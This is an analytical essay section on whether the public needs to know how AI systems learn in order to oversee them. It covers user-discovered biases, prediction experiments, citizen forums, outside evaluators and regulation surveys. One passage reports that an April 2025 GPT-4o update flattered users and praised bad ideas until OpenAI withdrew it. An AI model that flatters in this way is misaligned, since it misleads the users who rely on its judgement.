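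Twitter said it had tested the system for bias before using it. The users had found something those tests missed, but their evidence was weaker than it looked. Swapping the ties ruled out one explanation, but the test still used the same two faces, so it couldn't show what would happen with other pairs. One user pointed out that single examples could not establish a pattern, and another ran 92 trials with a standard set of photographs. Even 92 trials are too few to detect a modest bias reliably, because a fair system would often favour one group in 40% to 60% of them by chance.

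In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Twitter's own researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) found systematic disparities in cropping and identified one way the system could amplify them. A model scored each point in a picture by how likely people were to look at it, and the software centred the crop on the point with the highest score. If one face scores 0.81 and another 0.80, the software always centres the crop on the first, so a tiny difference in scores can decide who appears at all.

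In a summary published in May 2021, Twitter reported that its automatic crop departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people over Black people, and by 8% in favour of women over men. The users were right about the racial bias, though it was milder than their examples suggested. Yee and colleagues recommended dropping the automatic crop. They argued that statistical measures of fairness can't capture all the harm a crop may do, and that users should have more control over how their pictures appear.

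The company might have looked into cropping sooner. In January 2019 a user pointed out a preview that cut off the heads of two women but not those of the two men beside them. Hardly anyone joined in, and the complaint had little effect. Shen and colleagues cannot explain why it had so much less effect than the 2020 complaint, but suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more alert to racial bias in 2020.

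Makers miss such faults partly because they don't foresee every use of a system, and partly because they may lack the background to recognise a harm. One team spent months removing racial and gender bias from software that wrote captions for images. After releasing the software, the team learned that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". A person can notice this mistake without any theory of how the software learned. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) also cites behavioural studies in which users found harms that experts' audits had missed.

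Users of a generative system, ChatGPT, found a fault in much the same way in April 2025. Within days of OpenAI updating GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, people were posting examples of it flattering them and praising bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update and later explained that its standard evaluations and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. It had not tested specifically for flattery before release.

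OpenAI thought that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed to the flattery. Some of the ChatGPT users interviewed in 2023 believed that the system learns which replies people like and produces more of them. Their theory fits this episode well, but people didn't need it to notice the flattery, and only the company had the records needed to find the cause.

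### Suspicions that users cannot settle

Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and searched news and social media for more. Their collection can't show how often users' suspicions are right, because unfounded ones are less likely to make the news. Two of the cases they studied in depth show that a complaint can attract a lot of attention without proof, and that one backed by proof can attract little.

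Many small business owners believed that Yelp, a review site, hid their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums and watched what happened after calls from its sales staff. Others suggested that Yelp was filtering out reviews from accounts that looked fake. Almost 700 lawsuits followed, but none succeeded, and no one proved the bias.

Users of the hotel site Booking.com complained that giving a hotel the lowest mark on every question produced an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could prove the fault by repeating this test, but it drew little publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1 and let guests choose the overall score themselves.

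The difference is that the hotel guests knew both the marks they had entered and the score that came out, while a restaurant owner could not see which reviews Yelp would have shown if the restaurant had bought advertising. Establishing that kind of bias requires comparing many similar businesses that did and did not advertise, which is difficult without the company's data.

People whose income depends on an algorithm have more reason to test their theories, and they share what they learn. Sophie Bishop's *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (2019) draws on time spent among beauty vloggers and interviews with ten full-time vloggers. They exchanged theories and strategies to keep their audiences and earnings steady, and Bishop treats this gossip as a form of expertise.

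MacDonald (2023), in *How It Actually Works*, is more sceptical. He studied YouTube videos in which self-styled experts explain the site's algorithm, and found their knowledge largely speculative. Even when the theories are wrong and don't help the creators who believe them, the videos benefit YouTube by supporting its claim that the algorithm is objective and teaching creators to value and format their work accordingly.

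### Predicting 25 algorithms

Popowski and colleagues scored people's theories in a 2026 experiment with 1,250 Americans and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts. They assigned about 50 people to each algorithm. They registered their hypothesis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

Each person first studied a feed of posts that the algorithm ranked very high or very low. They then answered practice questions, guessing which of two new posts would rank higher and learning whether they were right. The test repeated this task without feedback. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

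The researchers reasoned that to build a mental model, a person must recognise what matters in a system, combine it into one idea, and apply that idea as the system does. They derived one condition from each step and predicted that people would need all three.

| Condition | What it requires | An algorithm that failed only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The concept comes easily to mind in that setting | Rank posts by commas as a share of all punctuation |
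| Compact | The person can hold the concept as a single idea | Take likes minus 20 times retweets, then divide by views |
| Aligned | The person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way | Rank posts by likes, with random noise added to the counts |

Five algorithms met all three conditions. They ranked posts by likes, date, severe toxicity, writing quality, or how factual they sounded. People predicted these with 85% accuracy on average, compared with 54% for the other 20. Accuracy was 79.6% for the hardest of the five to predict and 61.6% for the easiest of the other 20. Meeting only one or two of the conditions showed no clear benefit.

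This explains why a complex system can be easier to predict than a simple one. The researchers used GPT-4o to rank posts by writing quality, and no participant could have followed its inner workings. But people already have an idea of good writing, and theirs was close enough to the model's to help them predict the ranking. Ranking posts by their number of commas takes only a few lines of code, but it was harder to predict because few people think of commas when they look at political posts.

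Part of the result is nearly true by definition, because the researchers count an algorithm as aligned only if people apply its concept much as it does, and nobody can predict random noise. The other two conditions are more informative. People did little better than chance on the comma ranking, even though it was perfectly consistent.

The experiment is encouraging for defenders of folk theories in one respect, because it shows that people can learn to predict a system accurately within 20 minutes without any explanation of how it works. But when the algorithm had nothing to do with likes, replies, retweets or views, 44% of people still thought it did. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm correctly or nearly so, and 125 of those 133 had one of the five predictable algorithms. Popowski and colleagues expect people to have trouble predicting many real feeds, because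 those feeds combine too many signals to form one idea.

Some people also predicted well for the wrong reason. The posts used for the likes algorithm always ranked the same by likes as by retweets, so a person who thought retweets mattered could get full marks. Two people whose algorithm counted words such as "I" and "we" scored almost perfectly by ranking lower the posts that were 15 to 17 days old. Their rule worked only because of a coincidence in that set of posts and would probably fail on others.

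Popowski and colleagues add that detecting errors often requires some understanding of a system's internals. This seems to conflict with the evidence from Twitter, but the tasks differ. A user has to know who was in a picture to notice that the preview left someone out, but predicting which picture the system will crop badly next is harder. The researchers give the example of someone who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery and needs to know exactly where the platform draws the line between acceptable and inappropriate posts.

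### What outputs cannot show

Two chatbots could give identical replies even if one company deletes every conversation after a day and the other keeps them all to train its next model. A user could predict every reply correctly without knowing which company had kept her conversations.

Users can occasionally test a suspicion by setting a trap. In July 2023, players of the online game World of Warcraft suspected that some news sites were using software to turn Reddit discussions into articles. One player posted an excited message about Glorbo, a made-up new feature, and a gaming site published an article about it the same day.

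The trap worked because the word was unique and the site used it within hours. Catching a company that trains on private chats would be much harder. The new model might not appear for months, and one made-up word among billions might never turn up in its replies. Such a trap also couldn't confirm a deletion, because the company may still have the message even if its chatbot never mentions Glorbo.

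The argument that folk theories are useful knowledge is good for failures people can see, but weak for hidden ones, such as a company keeping a conversation it promised to delete.

### Declarations against training

In September 2024, hundreds of thousands of people on Instagram shared a notice headed "Goodbye Meta AI", which denied Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, permission to use their personal data. The notice also warned that failing to post it might have legal consequences. Meta replied that sharing the notice did not count as a valid objection. Similar notices had circulated on Facebook since at least 2012, when users claimed copyright in their posts by citing a misspelt international treaty.

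The people who shared the notice seem to have treated a public declaration as binding on the company, like a "no trespassing" sign. But posting it did not change any settings or remove anything from Meta's data. If the company trained on public posts, the text of the notice could end up in the training set. Defenders of folk theories propose judging them by what they let people do. By that standard, the notice fails as a way to keep data out of a model.

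Defenders can reply that this criticism misreads the purpose of the post, which is to demand that companies ask before they train on what people have written. Bucher's concept includes what people think algorithms should be, and the BreadTube creators similarly expressed their values by knowingly doing things that lost them viewers. A person can coherently demand consent without understanding model weights, even if they are wrong about how to enforce it.

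The number of shares is still a poor measure of how many people firmly hold this view. Cotter observes that some BreadTube members may have promoted smaller creators only to stay in line with the group, and copying a notice takes even less commitment. Some people probably shared the notice just in case, because sharing was easy and the notice came with a legal warning.

The notice's wording also makes the reply harder to accept. It reads like a legal document rather than a petition, so some people who posted it may have believed they had already objected. They would then have had no reason to look for a setting or form that works, where one exists. Such controls are easy to overlook anyway, and few people in the British survey of chatbot users had opted out of training.

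Sharing the notice may also have made some people curious enough to look for the real controls. Researchers could test this by asking people who shared it, and similar people who did not, whether they later used those controls. Until someone does this, the notices are better evidence that many people want a say over training than that their folk theories help them get one.

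## The view that citizens need not know the mechanism

Citizens oversee medicines, aircraft and nuclear power without knowing how they work, and some people think citizens can oversee AI the same way. On this view, voters judge results, say what they value, and decide whom to believe about the rest.

Medicine is a good precedent because even regulators often manage without knowing how a drug works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. When they license a drug, regulators mainly want to know whether patients who took it in a trial did better than similar patients who didn't, and what harm it caused.

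The public can judge some results directly. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, governments around the world grounded the aircraft. Passengers who refused to board a 737 MAX didn't need to understand the software that had pushed the planes' noses down.

Other decisions depend on values. In 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Engineers could estimate the chance of an accident, but they couldn't tell voters how much risk to accept in return for electricity.

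AI is harder to judge by its results than air travel, because plane crashes make the news, while users can't see whether a company has kept a conversation it promised to delete. Patients have a similar problem with a drug that slightly raises the risk of a heart attack. No patient can tell whether the drug caused their own, so they rely on people who compare thousands of medical records. The case for oversight without knowledge of the mechanism therefore depends largely on whether voters can find someone they trust to assess the results for them.

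### Five insurance measures in California

In November 1988 Californians voted on five complicated measures to reform insurance. The insurance industry sponsored Propositions 104 and 106 and fought Proposition 103, a consumer group's plan to cut rates by 20%. *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) used a survey of 339 voters to examine whether people had to know the details of the measures to vote the way well-informed voters did.

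Lupia compared three groups of voters: those who knew the details of the measures and the insurance industry's position, those who knew the industry's position but few details, and those who knew neither. Voters who knew only the industry's position voted much like those who also knew the details, while those who knew neither voted differently. Proposition 103 was the only measure to pass, with 51% of the vote, although insurers had spent far more than its supporters.

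Lupia's dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, adds laboratory experiments and a spatial model, in which each policy is a point on a line and people prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal. To see how a shortcut can work in such a model, suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly the law treats insurers. The current law is at 2 and the insurers' ideal is 1, so they oppose any new law above 2. A voter who hears that they oppose a measure can infer, without reading it, that it is stricter than the current law. If her ideal is 6, she should vote for it, because every point between 2 and 10 is closer to 6 than the current law is.

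A voter whose ideal is 3 gets less help, because he would prefer a new law only if it fell between 2 and 4, and the insurers would also oppose a law at 9. The shortcut works best for people who want a big change, and moderates may still have to learn what is in the measure.

The survey has limits as evidence. Voters who knew the industry's position may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their votes. Lupia also used the well-informed voters as the standard, but voting like them is reassuring only if those well-informed voters chose what served their own aims.

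### When a shortcut works

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins developed the theory in their book *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). Newswise (1998) quotes them as saying that a reasoned choice requires "the ability to predict the consequences of actions", not full information. Voters can get that ability from an adviser who knows more than they do, if they have a reason to trust the advice. The adviser may want the same things they do, face a penalty for lying, or be likely to have the advice checked. Voters must also know who is giving the advice, since they can't judge the interests behind an anonymous advertisement.

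The positions of California's insurers were a useful cue for voters because the insurers' interests were obvious. Voters didn't have to trust the insurers, since knowing what they supported was just as useful for deciding what to vote against.

AI companies are a less useful cue because they disagree. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Companies may also support a rule because it requires little of them or because it burdens competitors, so voters can't tell from their support whether the rule is strict.

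Political parties usually give voters an easier cue, but American parties have not settled their positions on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Ted Cruz, a Republican, had championed the proposal, and Marsha Blackburn, also a Republican, led the move to remove it. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, would not co-sponsor a forthcoming AI bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican. That could be an early sign of a party divide or a disagreement over one bill. Until the parties take clearer positions, voters can infer little about what an AI bill would do from which party backs it.

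### Evaluators who need the company's permission

Outside evaluators could fill this gap. They test AI systems and publish what they find, much as crash investigators do for aircraft, but they usually need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models and internal records.

One example is METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its list of assessments between March 2023 and September 2026 includes 12 partnerships with developers and three assessments done without any company's involvement. Those three all covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights.

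An evaluator with access can see things that the public can't. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose any non-public information. It stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

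METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR (2026) published both its original review and the updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see how METR changed its assessment, but they can't check the removed passages.

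New agreements in autumn 2026 gave evaluators more freedom. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These four can publish independently on agreed subjects, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

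The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect. An examiner works for a public authority and the bank can't refuse the visit, whereas METR's staff work inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

METR has still used this access to criticise Anthropic. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders had to take much of METR's argument on trust.

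Lupia and McCubbins's theory suggests that criticism in such reports deserves more weight than reassurance. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill risks something when it criticises the company and little when it reassures the public. But most voters have probably never heard of METR. They would have to learn of its findings from journalists or politicians, and then decide whether to believe them.

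### Small groups that learn for everyone else

Another approach is the mini-public, in which a few ordinary citizens study the subject and advise the rest. Organisers usually choose the members by lot, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask for recommendations. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a version called the deliberative poll, in which members answer the same survey before and after the discussions and don't have to agree on anything.

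In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held four such polls on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its volunteer panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in taking part, and 1,545 did. Another 1,108 formed a control group that answered both surveys without joining the discussions.

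Participants received arguments for and against each proposal in briefing materials that an advisory committee had vetted. They spent a weekend in small video discussions, where software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet people to talk. Each group also prepared questions for panels of experts with competing views.

Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by age, gender and education, and think the results generalise to each country's population. But this weighting can't fully correct for a sample that is unusually interested in the subject. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while the Pew Research Center had found in July 2023 that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT.

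In November 2025 Meta and the same laboratory held a forum on AI wearables, such as glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 319 Americans took part. More than half of them used a chatbot that answered questions using the briefing materials.

Both forums tested what participants knew. The questions were not identical, so the useful comparison is between the answers before and after each event.

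| Question, with the share of Americans who answered correctly | 2023 forum | 2025 forum |
|---|---|---|
| What is a hallucination? | 34.0% before, 49.6% after | 38.4% before, 55.0% after |
| What data do large language models use? | 19.5% before, 24.4% after | 12.0% before, 13.4% after |
| How do chatbots work (2023), or how do AI models learn (2025)? | 29.5% before, 37.3% after | 40.0% before, 47.2% after |

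People learned the meaning of a word more easily than they learned about training. The 2023 briefing contained the answer to every question, but most participants in all four countries still gave a wrong answer to the one about how chatbots work. In Brazil, the share of correct answers fell slightly.

They still changed their minds about policy. In 2025, opposition to glasses that start recording on their own rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for no rules on their use in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. Most people can decide whether a stranger's glasses should film them without knowing how a model learns.

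The 2025 report uses its control group only to check that the two groups were similar at the start, so it can't rule out that some opinions would have changed anyway. The 2023 report compares the changes in both groups. On a scale from 0 to 10, support for chatbots using past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.1 points more among Brazilian participants than in the control group. The difference was 0.6 points in the United States and 0.5 in Spain.

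Some changes in the 2023 results are stronger evidence than others. The researchers tested 36 proposals in each country, so if the forum had no effect, about two per country would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). Four passed in the United States and 11 in Spain. The result on past conversations is more convincing than most because it appeared in three countries.

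Participants in those three countries also became more favourable to chatbots using past conversations if users know about it and can see and delete their chat history. People clearly want to know what a company does with their conversations and to control it. But many chatbot users in the British survey by Malki and colleagues wrongly expected that deleting a chat would also remove it from the model. If forum participants made the same assumption, they approved a weaker protection than they thought. Organisers could correct that assumption with one sentence about training, without explaining the rest of the mechanism.

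### A panel that left the mechanism out

The Belgian government used a different design for a panel in 2024. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that ran the panel with two other firms, reports that the organisers sent letters to 16,200 people across the country, half of them in less favourable social and economic circumstances. From the 1,170 people who volunteered, the organisers chose 60 by a lottery that balanced region, age, sex and other characteristics. Members received 320 euros and were offered child care, as well as hotel rooms if they lived far away. The panel met over three weekends in Brussels, and only three people dropped out.

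The organisers left out any description of how AI works because they considered the citizens' expertise "social and human, not technological". Members watched demonstrations of 15 applications, in fields such as health and defence, and then questioned experts. In its nine key messages, the panel asked for people to be involved throughout important decisions that use AI, not just at the end. It also suggested that the European Union should be able to check the data used to train AI models and force companies to withdraw systems that break its rules.

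These are sensible aims, and the panel reached them without a lesson on how AI systems are trained. But some members felt they lacked information. One abstained on the message about human involvement because he felt he had been able to contribute very little to the debate. Another said it was logical that the panel had little to say about the economic system, since its members knew less about it.

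The organisers surveyed attitudes but not knowledge. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Trust in the Belgian government hardly changed. The panel had only 60 people and there was no control group, so these figures can't show what the Belgian public would think after the same three weekends.

### Who chooses the briefing

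Organisers can influence a mini-public's conclusions through the speakers and questions they choose. Petit and Oleart attended the Belgian panel, and in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) they accuse it of "citizenwashing", or using citizens' participation to make existing policy look democratic. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart noticed that trade unions and critical campaigners for data rights and digital justice were absent.

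They also report that the organisers thought participants had become too critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the speakers for the last session to restore the balance. Trust in AI may therefore have risen because of either what participants learned or which speakers they heard.

A briefing can frame a discussion even if it leaves out the mechanism. The organisers avoided a formal introduction to AI because they thought it would impose a framework on the discussion. Petit and Oleart reply that members got a framework anyway, from a list of books and films the organisers had given them. The list included works by senior figures at Microsoft, dystopian science fiction and the television series *Black Mirror*. In early discussions, members also had no shared idea of what AI was.

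Defenders of mini-publics answer that outsiders can check the material. In November 2025, 503 people from India and the United States took part in a forum on AI agents. Groups including the Center for Democracy and Technology vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Voters who never attend a forum also hear about AI from companies and campaigners, and usually nobody checks what they hear for balance.

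Even if the answers are vetted, the sponsor can still influence the questions. Meta, which sells AI glasses, co-organised the 2025 forum on wearables. Participants considered who should control the glasses and make rules for them, but the reported proposals did not include a ban on selling them. About 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions. Organisers could measure the effect of a briefing by randomly assigning groups to read a version written by a company or one written by its critics, then comparing the groups' conclusions.

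### What happens after the last session

A mini-public educates only its participants. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, objects that everyone else must then defer blindly to them: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." In Belgium the organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came.

Since 2010, Oregon has addressed this problem by having panels of about 20 voters spend several days studying a state ballot measure and write a one-page statement about it. The state prints the statement in the official pamphlet it sends to voters, who can ignore it. The panel works like one of Lupia's shortcuts because voters can see who wrote the advice, and choosing the members by lottery makes it unlikely that they all share a financial interest in the result. But members face no penalty for being wrong, so voters still have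 to trust that nobody misled them.

Organisers can also let the public compare its own views with the group's. In November 2025 a university research centre in Switzerland brought together 40 citizens, who made 20 proposals on AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents these alongside a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. This is more useful to an outsider than the proposals alone, because a large difference would lead readers to ask what the 40 had heard that the others had not.

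Sponsors can also ignore the advice. European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the Belgian panel met. In *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU acknowledged that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the law. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, said the panel's vision would inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government. Petit and Oleart think the organisers never designed the panel to serve a concrete policy objective.

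Meta's forums have had no clearer effect. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) announced that Meta was publishing the results of its 2023 forum so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to use such advice but that "the commitment is very real". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what participants wanted, such as a chance to approve an agent's actions before it completes them, but names no product that Meta changed in response. Meta may have used the results privately, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

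A sponsor can prevent this by committing to a response before it knows the result. British Columbia's government promised to hold a referendum on whatever voting system its citizens' assembly proposed, and it did so in 2005. The plan failed because 57.7% of voters supported it and 60% was required. An AI company could likewise promise either to adopt a forum's recommendation on, say, the use of past conversations or to publish its reasons for refusing, and let an outside evaluator check that it kept its promise.

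## Whether beliefs about learning change demands for regulation

If people ask for remedies that fit what they think caused a problem, their beliefs about how AI learns should affect the rules they want. Suppose two parents find that a homework chatbot has given their children dangerous advice about dieting. One thinks an employee wrote the advice, and the other thinks the model picked it up from its training text. Their beliefs might affect how much regulation they want, what kind they want, or whom they blame. For example, they might want equally strict rules, but the first parent might want the company's approved answers inspected while the second wants the chatbot tested in thousands of conversations. Evidence for one of these effects doesn't establish the others.

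### Safety and innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They first asked how strongly respondents agreed that AI "requires regulation". On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint.

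They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choices. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, and the rules would apply either nationally or internationally. Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short account of the benefits and risks.

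People chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation. These figures understate the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 61% of the time and innovation about 39% (0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × 0.61 ≈ 0.56).

The other two features mattered less. People preferred governments to firms, and international rules to national ones, by about 3 points each. The table gives the results by country. In the last three columns, a minus sign means people preferred the alternative.

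| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation (points) | Governments over firms (points) | International over national (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
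| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

Five of these differences are too small to distinguish from zero: safety in China and India, governments in India and South Africa, and international rules in the United States. The Indian, South African and British figures also depend heavily on a few respondents. The survey included few people with little schooling in those countries, so the survey company gave some of them 16 or 17 times the average weight to match the population. Without the weights, the preference for safety in China and India becomes statistically significant.

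The Chinese results show why it helps to separate how much regulation people want from what kind. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. They hardly cared whether it aimed at safety or innovation, but cared much more that the government should be in charge. If respondents had been asked only whether AI needs regulation, Chinese and British opinion would have looked almost identical.

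Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that policy in the major powers is out of line with what citizens want, most of all in the United States. The least popular combination was national self-regulation by firms to promote innovation, which they think resembles the American approach. But the proposals gave only a short label for each feature, with no details about what a rule would cost or what a company would have to do. A person who chose safety might have been thinking of a ban, a test before release, or a right to correct entries in a database. The experiment therefore measures people's aims for policy, which is the part of oversight that depends least on knowing how a model learns.

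### What the knowledge questions measured

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to want regulation. This may not support the view that oversight needs an informed public, because they measured knowledge with three multiple-choice questions, none of which asked how AI systems learn. Respondents had to recognise face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and convincing fake videos as a feared consequence of AI. The wrong answers included an electric pencil sharpener and a reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles. About 23% got all three right.

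On the 7-point scale, these people scored 0.26 points higher in support for regulation than others of similar age, education, income, country and political attitudes. Several other differences were larger. People who saw AI as more of a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity, and people with the most education scored 0.66 points higher than those with the least.

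None of the three questions is about how AI learns. The one about fake videos tests whether a person has heard of a danger, and hearing of it might be enough to make them want rules. People probably know the name Anthropic mostly from the news. So the score may measure how closely people follow news about AI, including its dangers, more than how well they understand it.

People who got all three knowledge questions right preferred safety over innovation about as much as everyone else, but they more strongly preferred governments over firms. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, so its findings are more likely than their main results to be due to chance.

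As the researchers had predicted, people who see AI as risky preferred safety more strongly. So did people who find its consequences unpredictable or expect it to harm them personally. These are correlations. The researchers randomly varied the proposals but not what people knew or feared, so they can't tell whether making someone more afraid of AI would change their choices.

The survey included 1,632 "elite" respondents, with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, and 6,446 people with none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points stronger. This could matter for policy because most people who write AI rules would probably count as elite by this definition.

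Lundgren and Tallberg do not explain the gaps. Well-paid professionals may expect to gain more from AI, but another possible explanation is that the elite group came disproportionately from India and China. About 48% of Indian respondents and 35% of Chinese respondents were classed as high-income, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China also had the weakest preferences for safety, and China had the strongest preference for governments. Pooling the seven countries could therefore produce both gaps even if managers and manual workers within each country agreed. This may not be the whole explanation, because other surveys have found similar differences between elites and the public. Comparing the two groups within each country would show how much of each gap remains.

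### Fear, trust and party

Two studies from 2023 examine more closely which attitudes go with support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults. It measured support for slowing AI down, through public campaigns or government regulation, and for banning certain developments, such as AI that is smarter than humans.

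Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI and for bans. Bullock and colleagues measured it by averaging people's agreement with four statements, including one that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Among people with similar backgrounds and levels of trust, those whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher had, on average, 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans. The corresponding figures for trust in government, AI companies and AI itself were all smaller than 0.2 in either direction.

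This link is so strong partly because the questions overlap. A person who agrees that AI may harm future generations is already close to agreeing that governments should slow it down. People also answered both sets of questions in the same survey, so they may have tried to be consistent.

Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted government more were more supportive of slowing AI, but only after accounting for trust in companies and in AI. On its own, trust in government had almost no relation to support for slowing AI (a correlation of −0.05, where 0 means no relation and −1 or 1 a perfect one). People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust AI companies tend to want fewer restrictions. The measure of trust in government included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the finding may mean that people are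 more willing to support rules they think a government can enforce.

People who used or heard about AI more often were somewhat less supportive of slowing it down (correlation −0.21) and slightly less supportive of bans (−0.12). These links are weak, so many frequent users must have wanted restrictions too. In the whole sample, average support for both slowing AI and banning some of it was above the midpoint of the scale.

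*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany aged 14 and over. It used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each answer to the answers that help predict it. Software chose the arrows that best fitted the data, but the researchers ruled out some in advance, such as those from opinions about AI to age or voting intention. The arrows are based on correlations from a single survey, so they do not establish causes.

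About 90% of the Germans surveyed thought there should be legal requirements for AI. Their view of the rules the European Union was then planning was the best predictor of their answers, accounting for 33% of the variation. Voting intention accounted for 13%, whether they had recently come across AI in the media for 12%, and how well informed they felt for only 0.5%.

Fear that AI would become uncontrollable also barely predicted whether someone wanted legal requirements, but it strongly predicted how strict they wanted the rules to be. Among people who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48% thought the European rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. When nine in ten people already want a law, fear can hardly increase that number, but it can still affect what kind of law they want.

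Only about 23% of respondents had heard of the European rules, yet about 92% gave a view on whether the rules were appropriate. Most respondents therefore probably formed their view during the interview, perhaps by asking themselves how worried they were about AI.

The three studies seem to disagree about knowledge, but they measured different things. People who got more answers right on a short quiz about names and dangers supported regulation slightly more, people who encountered AI more often supported slowing it less, and how informed people said they were made almost no difference. Self-ratings are especially weak evidence because people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work (the "illusion of explanatory depth"). None of the three measures shows what someone thinks happens during training.

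### Changing what people read

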